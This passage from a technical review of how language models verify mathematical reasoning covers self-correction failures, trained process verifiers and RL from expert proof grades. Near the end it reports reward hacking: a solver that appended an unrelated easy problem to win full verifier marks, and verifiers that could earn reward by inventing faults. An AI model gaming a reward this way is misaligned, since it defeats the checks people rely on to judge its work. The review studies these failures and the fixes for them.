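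This turns checking into solving, which models had more practice at, but it works only if the answer determines the hidden number. In the bakery problem from the first section, the correct cost of $24 pays for 8 bags, or 48 rolls, so the model would not recover the 45 rolls the school needs. The flawed answer of $22.50 leads back to exactly 45 if the model again allows half a bag, so this check would favor the wrong answer.

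With an OpenAI model from 2022, backward checking raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. But the lower score came from a single answer per problem, while backward checking chose among several. When Weng and colleagues added backward checking to majority voting, which also uses several answers, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. For a weaker model, the gain over a single answer was a negligible 0.08 points.

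Another approach is to give the verifier less to check at once. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) first asked ChatGPT to judge whole solutions, 50 valid and 50 flawed from each of six datasets. On GSM8K it accepted 98% of the valid solutions but rejected only 4% of the flawed ones, and results on the other datasets were similar. They suspected that irrelevant material distracted the model, so they had the solver number the facts in the question and state which of these facts and which earlier steps each step used. The verifier then saw one step at a time, with only the premises cited for it, and a solution passed only if all its steps did.

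This format should expose errors such as the invented clue in the truth-teller puzzle, because the step that uses the clue has to cite a premise. Ling and colleagues found that models verified short steps of this kind quite reliably. But requiring every step to pass makes false rejections accumulate. If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step, it accepts about 60% of valid ten-step solutions. This may be why Zhao and colleagues got their worst results with separate conversations. Tyen and colleagues suggested the same explanation for their step-by-step checks. A verifier that sees only single steps also can't detect a missing argument, as in the proof about the circle.

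*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) splits the check by type of error instead. The open model Falcon-40B judged whether each step was relevant and consistent with earlier steps, and a program recalculated the arithmetic that the model extracted. A fourth score, which counted double, measured how probable the step's wording was under the model. Picking the highest-scoring of 40 solutions gave 45.9% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 29.2% for a random solution. But picking the solution with the most probable wording gave 40.5%. Averaged over nine datasets, the full method beat random choice by 12.6 points and choosing by probable wording by only 1.4.

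The model's judgements of relevance and consistency correlated only weakly with those of human annotators. In a coin-flip tracking task, for example, it tended to mark steps in which nobody flipped the coin as less relevant, although those steps matter to the result. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy check can improve the choice among many solutions, which is a much lower standard than judging a single solution correctly.

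### Why self-correction often makes answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models became less accurate after checking their own work. In the main experiment, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and that of the open model Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The size of the drop depended on the wording of the review prompt. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. None of the prompts improved its accuracy on GSM8K.

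Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported gains:

- Some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never got the chance to spoil a correct answer. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7%.
- A study in which copies of a model debated one another had not compared debate with a vote among equally many answers. With nine answers each, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%.
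- In a writing task, the review prompt had contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles whose solutions a program can check perfectly. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the vocabulary disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with its own criticism available, for up to 15 rounds. The first two columns of figures show how well GPT-4 judged solutions,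 and the others show how many of 100 puzzles each method solved.

| Task | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks, names first error | Program picks from 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 89.6% | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 93.5% | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 81.4% | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 99.5% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

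In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions. Its overall accuracy was still 72.4% because most of the solutions were invalid. It accepted a smaller share of the valid solutions than of the invalid ones, so its verdicts were no better than guesses. Checking a colouring requires no special knowledge, since you only have to look at each connection in turn, but GPT-4's criticisms often cited connections that did not exist.

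The two versions of Blocksworld have the same logic, yet GPT-4 accepted 84.5% of valid plans in one and 2.9% in the other. The ability that prompting drew out evidently depended on familiar wording. GPT-4 also rejected nearly every solution in two of the four tasks, so simply making it stricter would have made it a worse verifier on those tasks.

Differences in set-up explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Zhao and colleagues. The most important difference is what happens after a rejection. In a revision loop, a false rejection discards a correct answer, and the next attempt may be wrong. Suppose a model gets 955 of 1,000 questions right, and its review wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones. It will then reject 48 right answers and only 27 wrong ones. Even if it corrected all 27, it could easily lose more than it gained.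 This problem gets worse as the first answers become more accurate.

Selecting a solution from a pool tolerates more verifier error than revising one does. Selection needs only a ranking, so a verifier that is too strict or too lenient can still pick a correct solution if it scores wrong ones somewhat lower. If it misjudges one correct solution, the pool may contain others. Zhao and colleagues also averaged many verdicts, whereas the revision loops acted on one at a time. The choice of model may also explain part of the difference, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is newer than the GPT-4 used in the revision experiments.

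Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also distinguish choosing among answers from self-correction in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. Among studies up to May 2024, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that a model can check separately. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code.

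### Getting more out of a single reading

A method from July 2026 obtains some of the benefit of repeated checks from one. When a model gives a solution a mark from 1 to 5, it first computes a probability for each mark, and an ordinary grader keeps only the most probable one. If the probabilities are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, the result is 4. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the average instead:

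score = Σ p(g) × g,

where p(g) is the probability of mark g. In the example this gives 4.4, which the system can tell apart from a solution that scores 4.1. They also use a finer scale of 20 marks, repeat the evaluation, and split it into three criteria.

They tested the method on tasks that software agents carry out by typing commands. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the records of two attempts at a task and had to score the successful one higher. In one case, both attempts had produced a faster database query, but only one had properly tested that the query still returned the same results. Over 100 evaluations, whole marks on a five-point scale were higher for the right attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaged marks on the 20-point scale were higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong attempt 23 times.

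Across many tasks, one reading with averaged marks was about as accurate as 16 readings with whole marks. Repeating the averaged reading 16 times raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to biases that the repeated readings share.

When the full method was used to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, it raised the success rate on these tasks from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so the method captured a little over a third of the possible gain. It may do better or worse on written proofs, which lack the error messages and test results that the record of an agent's work often includes.

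### From prompting to training

Through context distillation, a model can learn to do without a long prompt what it does with one. A developer runs the long prompt on many solutions, saves the resulting checks, pairs each check with a short request such as "Is this solution correct?", and runs SFT on the pairs. Afterwards, the short request should produce the long check. This is ordinary instruction tuning on examples that the model wrote itself, and a model could very likely learn to split solutions into lemmas this way.

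Learning the procedure is not the same as learning to reproduce the results, because the parts of Zhao and colleagues' system differ in how well they would survive the change:

| Source of the gain | Could one reading by a tuned verifier reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Rewriting as theorem and lemmas | Yes, but the measured benefit was small |
| Averaging 50 verdicts | Partly, if the averages serve as training labels |
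| Comparing rival solutions | Only if the verifier learns to find the errors without a rival |
| A larger pool of candidates | No, because the verifier has one solution to judge |

Averaging a model's verdicts over many readings can remove random errors from training labels, but it doesn't remove the model's bias. Suppose a model rejects a certain wrong solution in 32 of 50 readings. The majority verdict is right, and a developer could use it as a label to train a verifier that rejects such solutions every time. But 38 of 50 readings accepted a wrong solution that gave the answer 6 to the AIME question. Training on that majority verdict would make the verifier more confident in its mistake.

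*ScalePRM* (2025) provides direct evidence of the first effect. In its experiments, a language model checked solutions, and its verdicts became training data for a verifier that judges individual steps. When the checking model was no larger than the verifier, training on single checks gave an F1 score of 61.8, and combining several checks of each step raised it to 65.1. Training on checks by a larger model that could see the correct answers gave 66.4. So repeated checking can improve the labels enough to produce a better verifier without an answer key or a stronger model, although the gain of 3.3 points is modest.

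Comparison is harder to train into a verifier. A developer could show the model a correct solution while it criticises a flawed one, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the trained verifier would have to notice the error without that help. It may learn to do so for recurring kinds of error, such as dividing bags that a shop sells whole. It is less likely to learn to notice a gap that the original model saw only because another solution had filled it. The verifier could also write its own solution for comparison before judging, but then it has to solve the problem again, and it will struggle on problems it can't solve.

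Zhao and colleagues' results therefore make it plausible that a verifier could be trained, but they don't show how good it would be. A more direct test would measure how often a single reading with the long prompt is right, train the model on those readings, and then measure how often a single reading with a short prompt is right on new problems. If the two rates matched, the model would have learned to work as well without the long prompt, but it would still make the errors of a single reading.

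Training, however, can go beyond what a prompt can elicit. With an answer key, rejection-sampling fine-tuning would discard the 38 readings that accepted the wrong AIME solution and train the model on the other 12. Prompting can't do this, because the prompt contains no information about which readings were right. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in their survey that fine-tuning makes self-correction possible when the training set is large, and that nobody had yet explored small training sets.

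## Supervised fine-tuning on labelled solutions and written critiques

OpenAI researchers trained verifiers of reasoning years before Zhao and colleagues published their conjecture. These verifiers learned from labelled solutions and gave scores without reasons, so they are not instruction-tuned models in the usual sense. But this work showed that training can improve verification, and later researchers reused its data to teach models to write critiques.

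### Training a verifier to give a score

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and trained a verifier on it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 training problems so that it could write solutions.
2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the key.
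3. They trained a second GPT-3 model on these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

This produced about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. After every token of a solution, the verifier estimates whether the solution is correct. The training loss penalises estimates that differ from the solution's label, and it also includes the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which improved the verifier. Estimating after every token also worked better in the end than estimating once, possibly because it encourages the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising which final answers are right.

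On the test problems, having the verifier pick the best of 100 solutions raised accuracy about as much as making the solving model 30 times larger. But the verifier may not have checked the reasoning very thoroughly. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suggest that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. Accuracy also began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

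Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, replaced outcome labels with process labels. People read solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The verifier reads a solution and predicts a label after each step, with the loss

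loss = − Σ log p(label of step i | problem, steps 1 … i).

This is the instruction-tuning loss applied only to the labels, and the sum stops at the first wrong step. To score a whole solution, the verifier multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 for every step scores 0.82, and lowering one step to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.08.

When this verifier, trained on step labels, chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. A verifier trained on outcome labels did only slightly better than majority voting, even though its training set was about ten times larger than the step verifier's. The ranking was the same on recent school examinations and mathematics contests, where each method chose among 100 solutions. The step verifier was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome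 verifier 63.8%, and majority voting 61.3%. On the calculus questions, however, the outcome verifier scored 68.9% and majority voting 80.0%.

### From scores to words

Generative verifiers usually write a critique before their verdict, but the simplest kind only answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. Either way, the probability of "Yes" is the score. Critiques of the same solution can differ, so the verifier can write K of them and average the results:

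score = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | problem, solution, critique k).

Solutions and critiques are both text, so a developer can put examples of both into one training set. Zhang and colleagues found that this joint training improved both abilities, and that generative verifiers outperformed scoring ones. Training on model-written critiques enabled the verifier to find subtle errors, even though some of the critiques contained mistakes.

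Generative verifiers might do better because of the reasoning they write or just because they answer in words. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *SWE-Lego*, using software agents that try to fix reported bugs in real programs. They trained two verifiers from Qwen3-8B on the same 18,000 records of attempted fixes, about 5,000 of them successful. Neither verifier wrote a critique. One had an extra output layer that produced a number, while the other answered "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability of "yes".

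The agent fixed 42.2% of the test bugs in a single attempt. With 16 attempts per bug, it fixed 46.8% when the scoring verifier chose among them and 49.6% when the yes-or-no verifier did. The two were about equally good at choosing from a few attempts, but the scoring verifier stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. Tao and colleagues suggest that answering in words makes better use of what the model learned in pretraining. The 2.8-point advantage is modest, though it appeared with both sizes of agent they tested. It is only slightly larger than the benefit of more training data, since the yes-or-no verifier reached 47.6% when trained on just 6,000 records.

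### Training on a thousand critiques or on millions of tasks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained verifiers on only 1,000 critiques. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length, check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept a critique only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, every verdict matched the human label, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They limited the length because the models tended to repeat themselves or start solving the problem instead of checking the solution.

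The 1,000 critiques cover about 8,100 steps, 625 of them incorrect, and use about 1% of the labels in PRM800K. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU. Khalifa and colleagues call the resulting verifier ThinkPRM.

Filtering larger sets of critiques by the final verdict alone, rather than by step, kept 128,000 critiques instead of 65,000, but the resulting verifier was substantially worse. Even the stricter filter can't catch a critique that calls every step of a valid solution correct without really checking.

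Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, used far more data. They collected 2.5 million evaluation tasks with known verdicts and trained two verifiers, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. The tasks include comparing two responses, finding a wrong step, judging a solution with or without a reference answer, and giving a mark from 1 to 5. Most of the data came without critiques to learn from, so the model had to write its own:

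1. Take a batch of new tasks, 50,000 for the smaller model or 250,000 for the larger one.
2. Have the current model write four evaluations of each task.
3. Discard every evaluation with the wrong verdict and keep one of the others at random. If all four are wrong, drop the task.
4. Delete the critique from 40% of the kept evaluations for the smaller model, or 60% for the larger one, so that the model also learns to give a verdict directly.
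5. Fine-tune the model on the result, starting with the tasks it got right all four times and ending with those it got right only once.
6. Repeat with the updated model and the next batch.

This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning in many rounds. Xu and colleagues preferred it to learning from a stronger model's critiques, because those may differ too much from what the trained model would write itself. They also preferred it to RL, which needs more computation and is less stable. But with four tries at a yes-or-no verdict, a model that guessed at random would have a 94% chance of being right at least once, so nearly every task would stay in the training set with a critique whose verdict was right by luck. The easy-first order at least leaves the more doubtful critiques until last. In a test of the method, this order raised the smaller model's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 but slightly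 lowered its accuracy at comparing responses.

Both of these methods need known verdicts, which *ScalePRM* replaces with repeated checks. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times without seeing the answer. A majority vote labelled each step correct or incorrect. The researchers then kept one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 examples built from such checks.

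### How much the same model improved

The table gives each model's scores before and after SFT, because the fairest measure of training is how much a model improves over its own starting point. In JudgeBench, a model gets credit only if it picks the correct one of two responses both before and after their order is reversed, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Starting model | Training data | Test | Before | After |
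|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,000 critiques | Omni-MATH verdicts | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,000 critiques | Omni-MATH verdicts | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 1,000 critiques | Omni-MATH verdicts | 55.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63,000 voted checks | ProcessBench | 52.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, briefly tuned | 2.5 million tasks | ProcessBench | 38.3 | 63.5 |
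| Qwen3-8B-Base, briefly tuned | 2.5 million tasks | JudgeBench | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.5 million tasks | ProcessBench | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.5 million tasks | JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 |

Every model improved, so SFT alone can make a model a better verifier. After training, gpt-oss-20B slightly beat the much larger gpt-oss-120B on ProcessBench and nearly matched GPT-5, which scored 84.6 with the same prompt. But the models' judgement seems to have improved less than most of the gains in the table suggest.

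The first three rows come from Khalifa and colleagues, who prompted the models for a verdict on the whole solution. They can't be compared with ordinary ProcessBench scores, which measure whether the verifier finds the wrong step. Much of the improvement in these rows came from more outputs ending with a readable verdict. Before training, 18.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs on Omni-MATH never ended or gave no readable verdict, compared with 2.3% after training. For the smallest model, the share fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. That model barely worked as a verifier before training, scoring 5.4 when random guessing would score 32.7.

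A better prompt produced part of the same improvement. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained models to look for the first wrong step before giving a verdict, QwQ-32B-Preview's score rose from 55.5 to 69.0, about three quarters of the gain from training. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 67.8 to 76.6, about half of the gain from training. These results fit the idea that the models already had the ability and training made it easier to bring out.

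FARE-8B had an unusually weak starting point. Xu and colleagues found the finished version of Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they took the base model and first gave it a short round of SFT on the outputs of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. FARE-8B improved on this starting point by 25.2 points on ProcessBench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. It beat the finished Qwen3-8B, which scored 56.7 and 52.3 with its long reasoning switched off, by only 6.8 and 3.4 points.

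FARE-20B started from a stronger model, gpt-oss-20B, but Xu and colleagues ran that model at its low reasoning setting. Letting it reason for longer might have closed part of the gap with FARE-20B, though each check would have taken more compute. The gains from fine-tuning also varied by task. Scores rose by 15.3 points for judging when an assistant should use a tool, but by only 0.6 points on a test of whether stylistic differences mislead a judge.

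*ScalePRM* reports the most informative results on what SFT changes. The table breaks down its ProcessBench score by problem source.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prompted | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| MATH | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.0 | 64.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 41.3 | 65.7 |

The improvement grew with difficulty, from under 3 points on grade-school problems to over 24 on the hardest set. If the model had failed on hard problems mainly because it didn't know the mathematics, SFT should have helped least there. The larger model that wrote the checks may have passed on some of its knowledge, but Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also improved when it was trained on single checks it had written itself, from 52.2 to the 61.8 mentioned in the previous section.

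The model gained almost ten points from examples that contained no answer key and no help from a stronger model. This resembles the context distillation described in the previous section. The prompt for writing the checks includes two worked examples of a teacher verifying a solution, and training presumably made that way of checking the default. This result is the best support here for what Zhao and colleagues proposed. Still, even with combined checks, where it scored 65.1, the model missed many errors. None of the starting models in these experiments has more than about 32 billion parameters, and SFT may do less for a stronger model that already checks carefully.

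### Whether writing the critique helps

The evidence that verifiers benefit from writing out their reasoning is mixed. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a scoring verifier that they trained from the same model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench. It was also better at choosing answers to physics questions and programming problems, subjects neither verifier had trained on. Its lead in physics was 8 points, but the test had only 86 questions, so this amounts to about seven questions.

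Other results suggest the opposite. FARE-8B scored 63.5 on ProcessBench with critiques and 63.7 without them, and it compared responses better without them. *ScalePRM* trained one verifier to mark steps as correct or incorrect and another to explain each mark as well. The verifier that gave no explanations scored higher, 67.5 to 65.7. But when Xu and colleagues made FARE-20B answer without any reasoning, its score fell from 84.4 to 73.3, about what gpt-oss-20B scored before training.

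One possible explanation is that writing critiques helps models that had learned to reason at length before they were trained to verify. ThinkPRM and FARE-20B start from such models, while FARE-8B and the *ScalePRM* verifiers don't. This would mean that SFT on critiques builds on an existing skill rather than creating one, but four verifiers are too few to be sure.

Scoring verifiers are also still competitive at small sizes. One of them, ActPRM-7B, reaches 76.0 on ProcessBench, well above FARE-8B, even though FARE's training data include ActPRM's training data. But ActPRM-7B doesn't give reasons for its scores that a user could inspect.

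### Picking solutions and rewarding solvers

Xu and colleagues also had FARE-20B choose among ten solutions to each problem by comparing them in pairs, without writing critiques. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and its last column shows what a perfect verifier would achieve with the same solutions. BigCodeBench is a set of programming tasks.

| Problems | Solver | One answer | FARE-20B's choice | Best possible |
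|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-72B | 63.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 41.8 | 56.8 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 49.0 | 60.2 |

On MATH, FARE-20B captured about nine tenths of the possible gain for each solver. Training made a large difference here. When both models wrote critiques, FARE-20B chose a correct Llama solution for 49.9% of the problems, compared with 29.8% for gpt-oss-20B. On the programming tasks, FARE-20B captured 40% of the possible gain for the weaker solver and 18% for the stronger one. Its training data came partly from MATH, which may explain part of the gap between MATH and programming, although Xu and colleagues filtered out text that overlapped with the tests.

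The smaller verifier, FARE-8B, sometimes lowered accuracy. On CHAMP, another mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B solved 75.2% of the problems when it gave a single answer, but 70.0% when FARE-8B chose among ten answers.

A verifier can also supply the reward for training a solver with RL. *ScalePRM* used its verifier to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising the model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%. Rewarding the model for matching the answer key instead gave 43.9%. The verifier that explained its marks was the better source of rewards, even though it had scored lower on ProcessBench.

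This worked only because the researchers restricted the format of the solutions. Without the restrictions, the solver learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem it could solve. The verifier gave these responses full marks, and the solver's accuracy on three of the tests fell to nearly zero. SFT had taught the verifier to find errors in attempts at the given problem, but not to notice when a response answered a different one.

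Xu and colleagues also used FARE as a source of rewards, but they gave it the reference answers, so its task was to recognise equivalent answers, as specialised models such as xVerify do. The solver's average score on six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2, compared with about 39.6 when a program matched the text of the answers. This is little evidence of how well FARE checks reasoning, because it was prompted to compare only the final answers and ignore any errors in how the solution got there. SFT also had less room to improve the model, since gpt-oss-20B was already right 83.6% of the time on a hard test of answer matching and improved to 85.1%.

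### Whether both error rates fell

A user who has to accept or reject solutions needs to know the TPR and TNR, but none of these studies reports the two rates separately for its verifier. The published scores only limit what the rates could have been. The ProcessBench score h is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error. The lower of these two rates can't exceed h, and because the higher one can't exceed 100%, the lower one must be at least

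h / (2 − h).

For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Omni-MATH, the lower of the two rates was therefore at most 41.3% before the *ScalePRM* training and at least 48.9% after it. Whichever rate was lower before training must have risen, but the scores don't show whether that was the rate of accepting valid solutions or of catching errors, or whether the other rate fell. For gpt-oss-20B on the same problems, the lower rate was at most 68.2% before training and at least 66.5% after, so it may not have risen.

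The scores Khalifa and colleagues report are even harder to interpret. A coin flip would have a balanced F1 of 50, but they report 32.7 for random guessing on Omni-MATH. This suggests they used the ordinary F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of accepted solutions that are valid, and so depends on the base rate.

Best-of-N results don't show how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions, because a verifier can rank solutions well and still accept too many of them. Khalifa and colleagues note that the scores of generative verifiers tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to trade false acceptances against false rejections. A user who wants to accept fewer invalid solutions would normally require a higher score, but that does little if the wrong solutions that fool the verifier already score close to 1.

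### The labels and their faults

The easiest way to label solutions is to check their final answers against a reference. The best-known fault of this method is that it rewards bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. To measure the effect, Lightman and colleagues trained small verifiers on the same solutions with different labels. Verifiers trained on outcome labels from their large verifier, which could reject a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, did better than those trained on labels from answer matching. Those trained on the large verifier's step labels did best.

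The answer key can also be wrong. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print from GSM8K is about a party with 36 cans of soda. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The reference solution adds an extra 3, gets 25, and gives the answer as 11. A program that uses this key would label every correct solution to the problem as wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. Such errors should have little effect on training, but they limit how high a verifier's measured accuracy can be.

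Human step labels avoid these faults but cost much more. Lightman and colleagues made better use of their annotators' time by showing them wrong solutions that the current verifier had rated highly. In a simulation, labels on solutions chosen in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random. But the labels in PRM800K all describe one solver's work on one set of problems. A 7-billion-parameter scoring verifier trained on them gets 56.5 on ProcessBench, while one of the same size trained on automatic labels gets 73.5. This shows that human labels aren't always necessary, but not that automatic ones are better, because the amounts of data differ.

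Some automatic labels come from rollouts. A model continues a solution many times from a given step, and a program counts how often the continuations reach the known answer. If few do, the step was probably wrong. These labels can be mistaken, because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step, so developers have to filter them carefully. Math-Shepherd-7B, an early verifier trained this way, scores only 31.5 on ProcessBench.

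Injected errors come with perfect labels because the developer knows what they changed. For FARE, Xu and colleagues took correct instructions to software tools and added faults such as missing arguments or values of the wrong type. The drawback is that a verifier may learn to look for the kinds of error that a program can insert. It is much harder to write a rule that produces an unjustified leap in a proof, which was the most common flaw that strong models missed in the tests by Kong and colleagues.

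Showing a model the correct answer when it labels reasoning steps can make the labels worse. *ScalePRM* reports that its labelling model, when shown the answer, tended to approve flawed steps if the solution's final answer was right and to fault sound steps if it was wrong. The verifier trained on these labels scored 66.4, slightly below the 67.5 for one trained on majority votes made without the answer. The researchers also marked 788 steps by hand. The majority votes agreed with these marks on 89% of the steps and single checks on 76%, so even the majority-vote labels were wrong, or at least disputable, about one time in nine.

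Proofs are harder to label because they usually have no final answer to match, which also rules out rollouts. *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof counts as correct if its Lean version passes the check and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps correspond to it. Persuasive wording might still mislead the reviewing model, though it can't affect Lean's check. Mathematicians can grade the proofs instead, but this is slow and expensive, so it matters how much a verifier can learn from a small number of grades.

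## Reinforcement learning from expert grades of proofs

An expert can grade a proof faster than they can write a full critique of it, and reinforcement learning needs only the grade. Verifiers trained this way usually reject invalid proofs much more often than the models they started from. It is hard to tell how much of this increase comes from better judgement and how much from a stricter standard.

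### Why proofs need more than answer matching

A repunit is a number whose digits are all ones, such as 111. One competition problem asks for all the polynomials f that turn every repunit into another repunit. The answer is the family

f(x) = (10ʲ(9x + 1)ᵈ − 1) / 9, with integers d ≥ 0 and j ≥ 1 − d.

For d = 1 and j = 1, this gives f(x) = 10x + 1, which appends a 1 to the number. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's proof that states this family correctly. The proof then dismisses all other polynomials because there are infinitely many repunits, which doesn't rule any of them out. This leaves half of the problem unproved, but a program that compares final answers would accept the proof.

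Other proof problems have no final answer, and even when an answer can be checked, solutions with faulty reasoning can pass the check and enter training data. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a trained verifier to examine a popular set of training solutions that had all passed an answer check, and estimated that 7.0% contained faulty reasoning.

### Rewarding the right grade

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most influential recipe in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, with a preference for olympiads and for problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts were short and error-prone. Mathematical experts graded a random sample of the proofs on a three-level scale:

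- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then describes the faults it finds and predicts the grade. Its reward is

reward = format × (1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|),

where the format term is 1 if the output contains both an analysis and a grade, and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0, a prediction of 0.5 earns half the reward and a prediction of 1 earns nothing.

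This reward slightly favours the middle grade. If the three grades are equally common, a verifier that always predicts 0.5 earns 2/3 on average, while one that always predicts 0 or always predicts 1 earns 1/2.

Like most of the other researchers in this section, Shao and colleagues used an RL method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of analyses of the same proof, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every analysis in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that proof.

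### Closing a loophole with meta-verification

The reward depends only on the grade, so a verifier can earn full reward while inventing faults. For example, the earlier proof about the circle fails because it never shows that a shortest curve exists. A verifier that graded it 0 for an imaginary mistake in the curvature calculation would earn the same reward as one that graded it 0 for the missing argument. This problem arises only with flawed proofs, because a verifier that gives a proof full marks has no faults to report.

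Shao and colleagues closed it by training a second model, the meta-verifier. Experts read analyses written by the first verifier and graded them 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the predicted grade. The meta-verifier learned to predict these grades through the same kind of RL. They then continued to train the verifier with the reward

reward = format × score × meta,

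where score is the term 1 − |predicted grade − expert grade| and meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied together, a correct grade that rests entirely on invented faults now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted grades were as accurate as before. However, training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from this same meta-verifier, so the average would probably have risen even if the analyses had not improved. Fresh grades from the experts would have been better evidence. If the improvement is real, the verifier learned to give better reasons for its grades without grading more accurately, which would still help someone looking for an error.

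*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to verifiers of images. Having the verifier mark the fault with a box on the image worked better than having it describe the fault in words.

### Replacing the experts

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier as the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find, so they automated the labelling:

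1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
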